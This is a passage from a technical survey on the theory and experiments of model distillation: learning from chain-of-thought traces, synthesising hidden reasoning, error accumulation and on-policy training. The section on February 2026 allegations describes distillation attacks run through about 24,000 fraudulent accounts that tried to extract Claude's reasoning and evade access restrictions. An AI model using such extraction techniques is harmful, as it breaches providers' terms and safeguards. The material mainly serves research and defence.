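Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar separation for gradient descent on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If each gradient may contain a tiny error, a learner trained only on the answers and limited to polynomially many gradients does no better than chance in the worst case. When training also supplies the correct intermediate parities, a single gradient update is enough. The network has a built-in function that computes the parity of two bits, so training only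 has to find which positions to combine.

Traces can also be shorter if each step computes more. Malach showed that parities on $n$ bits need only about $\log n$ intermediate tokens, but each step follows a more complicated rule, which takes more data or time to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable bound for transformers that learn the parity of all the input bits with intermediate steps, and a much weaker one for those that learn it without them.

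Hiding the trace makes noiseless parity hard only for weaker learners. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination learns it efficiently from answers alone. For the 100-bit example, it needs slightly more than 100 answers, compared with 30 traces, and either method takes a fraction of a second.

Now suppose the source computes every running sum correctly but flips the final answer 10% of the time. A learner that sees the trace can still identify the subset after 30 examples. But a learner that sees only the answers must now solve the noisy parity problem, which no efficient learner can do under the Noisy Parity Assumption.

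No efficient classical learner can copy the function based on the Diffie–Hellman assumption from inputs and outputs alone, but two traces would be enough if the source wrote down the number it reached after each input bit. One trace would be for an input that starts with 0 and the other for an input that starts with 1. Each trace shows the number reached after the first bit, and the learner can use that number to compute the remaining steps without the key for every other input with the same first bit.

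### How many traces are enough

Three papers from 2026 reduced the number of traces that Joshi and colleagues' bound requires. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the factor $\ln T$, so their bound for learning from traces doesn't depend on the traces' length, but it contains another factor that can be very large for some classes. They also showed that, without traces, the number of answers needed can grow with $T$ at practically any rate between constant and linear, such as $\sqrt T$, depending on the class.

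Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then found the best possible bound. For binary tokens it is

$$O\Big(\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

the same as for learning to predict a single token. It holds even if the copy must reproduce the entire trace and one wrong token counts as failure. But the method behind the proof builds a graph of all the traces that the class could produce for the training prompts and the new prompt. This is far too slow in practice.

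*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reached the same bound for binary tokens with a much simpler method. The method trains several copies, each on a random resample of the traces, and chooses each token by majority vote. For $T=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, 18 copies are enough. A single copy that fits all the training traces can't always avoid the factor $\ln T$, because it has to be right at every step. With voting, different copies may make mistakes at different steps, as long as most of them are right at each step.

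These bounds treat all traces as equally informative. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, instead measure how quickly traces expose wrong candidates. For the true rule $f$, their measure is

$$\mathcal I(\varepsilon)=\min_h\big(-\ln\Pr[h\text{ and }f\text{ agree on the trace and the answer}]\big),$$

where $h$ ranges over the candidates that give wrong answers to more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The number of traces needed is proportional to $1/\mathcal I(\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Consider a candidate that gives the wrong answer to 1% of prompts but a different trace for half of them. Reducing its chance of surviving to one in a million takes about 1,375 answers or 20 traces. If its trace differed only when its answer did, the traces would add nothing.

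### Correct traces from two sources

All these results assume that the same rule produced all the traces. A collection gathered from the web often mixes traces from models that reason in different ways. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a mixture can make learning infeasible again, even if there are only two sources, every trace is correct, and the learner knows which source produced each one.

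Traces can be correct and still contain no useful information. For example, suppose two sources decide whether a number from 0 to 59 is on a secret list made up of the intervals 10–19 and 40–49. Source A checks whether the number is in each listed interval. Source B checks whether it is outside each of the gaps, 0–9, 20–39 and 50–59. For the number 15, A writes "yes, no" and B writes "yes, yes, yes". For 25, A writes "no, no" and B writes "yes, no, yes".

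Now suppose that A explains only the numbers that aren't on the list and B only those that are. The copier then sees "no, no" with every negative answer and "yes, yes, yes" with every positive one, so it could have written these traces itself from the answers. If A had explained 15 or B had explained 25, the trace would have shown which interval the number was in.

With so few numbers, a copier could work out the intervals from the answers. In the proof, the answers come from the decryption function of an encryption scheme, and the intervals depend on its secret key. Learning from the answers is then infeasible under standard assumptions about lattice problems. Both sources are iterated linear thresholds, so an efficient learner could have learned either one from its traces on random prompts.

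The learner can still imitate each source separately and offer two complete responses to a new prompt. One of them will usually be right, but the learner can't tell which. In the example, it would offer "no, no" and "yes, yes, yes" for every number.

Joshi, Magen and colleagues also considered sources that take turns at random, with no labels to show which source wrote what. The copier could learn from one source's traces alone if it could pick them out, but without a way to do this, learning can be infeasible. Their proof needs a number of sources that grows slowly with the size of the problem, though they conjecture that two are enough.

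Learning becomes easy again if the copier can choose which prompts to get traces for and gets each batch of traces from a single source. That source then has to provide a trace for every prompt in the batch, including those for which its trace is informative. The algorithm starts with a large set of answered prompts, requests traces for a small batch and trains a rough copy. It then concentrates on the prompts that the copy got wrong and repeats these steps, possibly with another source. A weighted vote of the rough copies reaches any chosen accuracy. The batch size doesn't depend on the target error, and the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of 1/error.

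A customer who pays for access to a model with visible traces can collect data this way, but someone with a fixed archive of mixed transcripts can't. Joshi, Magen and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case results like theirs often don't reflect how hard a problem is in practice. But developers take care to make their training traces uniform, which suggests that mixed styles cause some trouble in real training too.

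### Training on synthesised traces

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hiding a trace protects a real model. They used an open model's traces to train a model that writes plausible reasoning for a given question, answer and summary. They then had it write reasoning for a target model's answers and summaries, and trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the result. Both students could already solve many of the test problems.

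The table shows the students' percentage scores when the target was GPT-5.4 mini. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. One version of the model that wrote the synthesised traces had learned from R1, and the other from a much weaker open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
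|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Target's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Synthesised traces, learned from R1 | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| Synthesised traces, learned from the weak model | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Training on synthesised traces raised Llama's score on MATH500 by about 10 points, from 42.1% to 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the larger gap between 52.4% and the 16.4% that Llama scored after training on answers and summaries, but most of that gap arose because training on summaries lowered Llama's score. Synthesised traces raised Qwen's score by 5 points on MATH500 and 15 on JEEBench.

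R1's traces are an even more demanding comparison, because anyone can get them without querying GPT-5.4 mini. For Llama, they were better than the synthesised traces on both benchmarks. For Qwen, they were equal on JEEBench and 4 points worse on MATH500. The commercial model's output therefore added little to the openly available traces. This is not very surprising, since R1 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues expect synthesised traces to help most when the target is much stronger than any open model, but the experiment with R1 doesn't test that case.

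The version that learned from the weak model came closer. Its synthesised traces were far better than the weak model's own, which left Qwen at only 19.7% on JEEBench. However, they improved on the untouched students by between 0.2 and 6 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, neither version improved on the untouched students.

More data helped in mathematics. With the R1-trained version, Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500 after 5,000 queries to the target and 80.8% after 15,000.

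In another experiment R1 was the target, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the synthesised traces with the real ones. Traces synthesised using the weak model and R1's summaries brought Qwen to 71.8% on MATH500 and 36.3% on JEEBench, compared with 72.2% and 43.7% for R1's real traces. Without the summaries, the scores fell to 66.4% and 29.7%, so in this case the summaries contained a good deal of useful information. Traces from the version that had learned from R1 itself sometimes produced better results than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because R1's traces contain dead ends, while the synthesised ones go straight to a known answer.

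Shen and colleagues trained a single model on the reasoning traces of four open model families and used it to write reasoning for answers from other models. They then trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on answers from GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer commercial model, together with the reasoning written for those answers. This student scored 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 8.9 points higher on the easier GSM8K problems than a student trained on the answers alone. A student trained on answers alone can be a weak baseline, as the scores in the table show.

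Shen and colleagues also cite several 2026 papers that report recovering hidden traces from commercial services.

### Why the theorem and the experiments agree

The theorem of Joshi, Vardi and colleagues applies to a learner that initially knows only the rule's class, and it guarantees failure only on the hardest rules in that class. Synthesised traces can't help with those rules. If an efficient program could fill in the missing steps from prompts and answers, so that one linear threshold explained them all, linear programming would find that threshold, and the learner would have broken the cryptographic assumption.

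The student models in the experiments had already learned a lot about solving mathematics problems. Such a student can propose a solution and compare its final answer with the known one. If it gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.9, about 12% of its attempts are entirely correct, so it needs about eight attempts on average to produce a correct solution. If it had to guess each step between two equally likely options, it would need about a million. Comparing final answers is a weaker check on the reasoning when there are few possible answers, because wrong reasoning then often leads to the right answer.

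Kim and Suzuki proved that their transformer can learn parity without being given traces of the intermediate sums if it uses extra data to check its own steps. The number of updates then grows only logarithmically.

The synthesised traces also contained knowledge from elsewhere, because the model that wrote them had learned from thousands of visible traces by R1 or a smaller related model. It only had to adapt that style of reasoning to new answers. In the theorem, the learner has no other model from which to learn how similar rules work.

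The experiments measure how well the student solves problems, which is a weaker goal than closely copying the original. Many derivations lead to the same answer, and the student can learn from any correct one. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether their traces resemble the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, and argue that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better student. Shen and colleagues also caution that a higher student score doesn't show that they recovered the original reasoning. Neither method helps much if a copier wants the distribution of the hidden traces, for example to study how a model makes mistakes.

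### The February 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

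According to the statement, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. An explanation written afterwards need not match the hidden trace, but the experiments with synthesised traces suggest it could still be useful for training.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Its statement describes this evidence but doesn't include the data. OpenAI made a similar allegation that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs, according to the online journal Just Security.

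Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when a company applies it to its own models. It objects to competitors who use it without permission, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic has responded by tightening account checks and using software to detect coordinated activity and requests for written-out reasoning. It is also developing ways to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation.

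Hiding the trace offers less protection for the abilities that most of the reported traffic targeted. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax concerned coding and using software tools. In such work, a model writes code, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The customer has to receive the code and tool requests to run them, so many of the intermediate steps are visible even when the reasoning between them is hidden.

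## Copying into a model that cannot match the original

Most of the theorems so far assume that the original belongs to the class of models from which the learner picks its copy. That assumption fails when a copier trains a small student on the output of a much larger teacher, because no choice of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. Learning theorists call this misspecification. According to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), a better algorithm or more computing cannot remove the resulting error, which depends only on the teacher and on what the students can represent. But a learner can also fail to find the best available student, and the added error can grow with the length of the text.

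### How errors accumulate

If a student picks a wrong token with probability 0.001 while the text so far is right, and writes only wrong tokens after its first mistake, a reply of 100 tokens contains about 5 wrong ones on average, and a reply of 1,000 tokens about 368. If the student recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. At first the number of wrong tokens grows with the square of the length $H$, because a longer text gives the student more chances to make a first mistake and has more tokens after it. The student can't learn to recover from the teacher's text, because that text doesn't contain the student's mistakes.

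Researchers who train robots from recorded demonstrations know this problem well, and many thought that it made recordings a poor source of data for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that log loss avoids it when the student can represent the teacher. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2,$$

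which lies between 0 and 2. The total variation distance is never larger than $D$. If the class has $N$ students and the learner picks the one with the lowest log loss on $n$ texts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its squared distance from the teacher is at most

$$\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

This bound has the same form as the first section's bound for a finite list of candidates. The length $H$ doesn't appear, so a copier needs no more texts when each is ten thousand tokens long than when each is ten. A student that is slightly wrong at every token loses a little likelihood at every token, and these losses add up, so the copier can rule it out with fewer texts when the texts are longer.

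The bound is independent of $H$ only if the student uses the same weights at every position, as language models do. If it used a separate rule for each position, $\ln N$ would grow in proportion to $H$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't increase the student's error. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear.

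### When log loss picks the wrong student

Suppose a teacher writes a marker, "common" with probability 0.99 or "rare" with probability 0.01, followed by $H$ bits. The bits are fair coin flips in common texts, while in rare texts each bit is 1 with probability 0.99. The copier has to choose between two students, both of which match the teacher's marker probabilities. Student A also matches the teacher on common texts, but in rare texts it writes each bit as 1 with probability 0.01. Student B matches the teacher on rare texts, but in common texts it writes each bit as 1 with probability 0.6.

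A is the better imitation. Its total variation distance from the teacher is at most 0.01 at any length, while B's is about 0.99 at 1,000 bits, because B's common texts contain about 600 ones and the teacher's contain about 500. But A's excess log loss is 0.065 bits per token and B's is only 0.029, so a copier who minimizes log loss will choose B, however much data they have.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure this kind of failure by an approximation factor $C$. A learner achieves $C$ if its copy $\hat P$ of the teacher $P^*$ satisfies

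$$D^2(\hat P,P^*)\le C\cdot\min_{P\in\Pi}D^2(P,P^*)+\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of students and $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks to 0 as the number of texts grows. In the example, the squared distance of B is 5 times that of A for 10 bits, 39 times for 100 bits and 98 times for 1,000 bits.

In general, log loss achieves a factor of order $H\ln W/\delta$, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the teacher's and a student's probability for any token. A copier can remove the $1/\delta$ by training several students on separate parts of the data and comparing them more carefully on the rest. It can also remove $W$ by reading the teacher's probability for each token in the data and mixing a little of it into the student's predictions during training, but the factor $H$ remains.

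Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, object that this growth comes from the choice of distance. B is the better student by KL divergence, with 29 bits over 1,000 tokens against 65 for A. They prove that log loss has a constant approximation factor in KL divergence, and that $H$ enters only through the error that more data can reduce. This holds for the quantity that training minimises, but it doesn't guarantee a copier text that passes for the original. The smallest KL divergence in the class can grow with $H$, as it does here, and a judge can easily recognise a copy that is 29 bits away.

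### Comparing whole texts

With unlimited computing time, a constant $C$ is possible for any class and any length. Rohatgi and colleagues use a method from statistics called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares students in pairs. If $r$ is the ratio of the probabilities that students $P$ and $Q$ give to a text, then $P$'s score against $Q$ on that text is

$$\tau(r)=\frac{1-\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt r}.$$

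The score lies between −1 and 1, and it is low if $P$ fits the text better than its rival does. The learner picks the student whose highest total against any rival is lowest. At 1,000 bits, A scores about −1 against B on almost every common text and 1 on almost every rare one. The average is −0.98, so the learner picks A. Because no text can count for more than 1, the rare texts don't outweigh A's advantage on the common ones, as they do under log loss, where each rare text adds about 6,500 bits to A's loss.

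The data therefore contains enough information to avoid error accumulation, but searching over pairs of students is impractical for a large class. Token-by-token methods can't achieve the same result in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any learner that fixes the student's rule one position at a time has a factor of at least order $H$ for some teacher, even if it knows the teacher's exact probabilities up to that position. In their construction, each position has its own rule and the best student's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$. For 100 tokens that is about $10^{-30}$, so a copy with a hundred times that squared distance would still be excellent. They leave open whether the same limit holds when the errors are large enough to matter.

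### Noisy parity as an obstacle to finding the best student

Another kind of efficient learner might still avoid the barrier. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on autoregressive linear models, in which each token's logit is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the text. If the teacher belongs to this class, minimising log loss finds a good copy in polynomial time.

For teachers outside the class, they assume that telling noisy parity on $n$ bits from coin flips takes nearly exponential time, longer than $2^{n^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c>0$. This is stronger than the Noisy Parity Assumption, which excludes only polynomial time, but no known algorithm contradicts it. It follows that no efficient learner achieves

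$$C=e^{(\ln\max(d,H))^{1-c}}$$

for any constant $c>0$. This expression grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so the theorem leaves room for a factor such as $\sqrt H$. It applies to copies of any form from which one can efficiently sample continuations, including copies that aren't linear.

The reduction starts from noisy parity examples $(x,y)$ in which 25% of the labels are wrong:

1. The learner replaces each label with $H$ tokens, each of which matches the true parity with probability slightly above ½. It can do this without knowing the parity. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the distributions of the number of 1s among the tokens when the parity is 1 and 0. If $y=1$, the learner draws this number from $(3p_1-p_0)/2$, and if $y=0$, from $(3p_0-p_1)/2$. Because $y$ is right three-quarters of the time, the result has distribution $p_1$ or $p_0$, whichever is correct. The signal per token is so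 weak that $p_1$ and $p_0$ are nearly alike, and neither formula gives a negative probability once the learner has cut off their negligible tails.
2. Some linear student comes close to this source. Its features are products of up to $t$ input bits, written as 1 and −1. The parity depends only on the sum of the secret bits, and the sum of 500 random bits lies between −100 and 100 for all but about 6 inputs in a million. A polynomial of degree 100 can therefore give the parity of nearly all inputs, although an exact formula needs degree 500. Its coefficients are enormous, but the student can scale them down because the signal is so weak.
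3. A learner with a small $C$ must then produce a good copy. Given a fresh $x$, the majority among the tokens of several continuations shows the parity, so it matches the label at least 5/8 of the time. With coin-flip data it would match half the time. The learner has therefore told noisy parity from coin flips faster than the assumption allows.

The proof uses texts of length $n^{3t}$, which is $10^{900}$ for $n=1{,}000$ bits and $t=100$. This is far longer than any text someone might copy, so the proof describes only how the difficulty grows. It also doesn't cover copiers who can read the teacher's probabilities. In this construction, such a copier could get the true parity from a single token's probability and then find the secret by Gaussian elimination. Whether such copiers face a similar limit is an open problem.

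A copier can also get more accuracy by using more computing time, at least when the vocabulary has only two tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues divide the text into blocks of $K$ tokens and apply an approximate $\rho$-estimator to each whole block. The blocks' errors add up, which gives a factor of order $H/K$. The running time is polynomial for constant $K$ but grows exponentially in $K^2$. With $K=H^{1/3}$, the factor falls to order $H^{2/3}$, and the time is roughly exponential in $H^{2/3}$.

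### Training on the student's own text

Engineers often try to reduce accumulated error with on-policy distillation. The student writes a reply, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each point in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes create. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) notes that a recipe from the company Thinking Machines Lab scores each token separately, so the student can learn from an unfinished reply.

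This requires the teacher's probabilities for prefixes that the student wrote, including unfinished replies. A copier can get these from an open-weight teacher but not from the leading commercial interfaces.

The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, which penalises a student for writing what the teacher wouldn't. A student that copies the common texts of the earlier example exactly and never writes a rare one has an infinite ordinary KL divergence, but its reverse KL divergence is $\log_2(1/0.99)$, or 0.0145 bits, whatever the length of the texts. A small student can therefore score well on this objective by leaving out what it can't imitate, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to copy rare behaviour.

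Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that common versions of this training can get stuck on a bad student. Suppose the teacher rarely begins a reply with "Obviously". One student nearly always does, but then continues just as the teacher would. A second student begins with the word as rarely as the teacher but continues badly after it. The second student is a much better copy, because it seldom writes the word. But if training starts from the first student, almost all the collected text begins with "Obviously", where the second student does worse, so the training never switches to it. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to prefixes that the student being evaluated would rarely write. Their algorithm needs as few texts as possible, up to a constant factor, but it keeps a separate weight for every candidate student, so it isn't practical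 for neural networks.

They also found that when the student writes the text and the teacher gives only its probability for each token the student wrote, the number of texts needed can grow by a factor as large as the number of tokens in the alphabet. This is because the teacher may give high probability to a token that the student never writes. Teacher-written text avoids this problem because the teacher's likely tokens appear in it. It is enough to reach the best rate if there is a bound on how much more probable a text can be under a student than under the teacher.

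In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation of why on-policy training often works better in practice. Teachers make random errors that the student shouldn't copy. If a teacher replaces 5% of its tokens with noise, only about one text in 28,500 stays clean for 200 tokens. They prove that a student trained only on the teacher's text needs a number of texts that grows exponentially with $H$ to match the noiseless teacher. A student that writes its own text and gets one token from the teacher at each point needs a number that grows only with $H^2$, because its own prefixes can stay clean while the noise in the teacher's answers averages out. This method needs only conditional sampling. The proof assumes that the student can represent the noiseless teacher, so the advantage it explains doesn't come from the student being too small.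 In experiments on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7 and on GSM8K problems, their version of on-policy training clearly beat training on the teacher's text when the teacher was noisy, and roughly equalled it otherwise.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured how error accumulated in students trained on recorded demonstrations, using control tasks of 50 to 450 steps. The results suggest that misspecification matters more than a shortage of data, though the students weren't language models.

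On-policy training doesn't reliably teach language models to recover from errors. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that when the student's text already contains an error, the training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's without making its answers more accurate. The teacher's probabilities describe how it would continue the flawed text, and it may continue without correcting the error. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) has the teacher write short continuations from selected points in the student's text, and reports improvements in mathematics and programming. It keeps them short because a long continuation takes the student back to text it wouldn't have written.

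### How much the student's size matters

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation on small students in 27 combinations of training route, student size and benchmark. Single-attempt accuracy rose on average for every student. But in all 27 cases it stayed below the share of problems that the same student had solved at least once in many attempts before training. Training barely changed that share, so it mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve. Smaller students stayed further below the teacher.

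A stronger teacher doesn't always help. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned quickly from weaker teachers but soon reached the limits of what they could teach, while a teacher too different from the student could give it harmful guidance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect when students train on text written by teachers. Small students do better with short reasoning traces from smaller teachers than with long ones.

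The loss from shrinking a model also depends on what the copier wants to keep. Ghita and colleagues compressed Qwen3-32B to 16% of its parameters, about 5 billion, and the student still sorted financial headlines reasonably well, but its general knowledge had already collapsed at much milder compression. They also distilled the model into itself, and estimate that the training process accounts for about twice as much of the lost performance as the reduction in size.

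Even an identical copy can look imperfect in such tests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B matched its own labels from another session only about 88% of the time, even though it always chose its most likely token. Parallel processors add numbers in varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change the answer over a long reasoning trace. Ghita and colleagues therefore scored their students against labels the teacher produced without reasoning, which were the same in every session.
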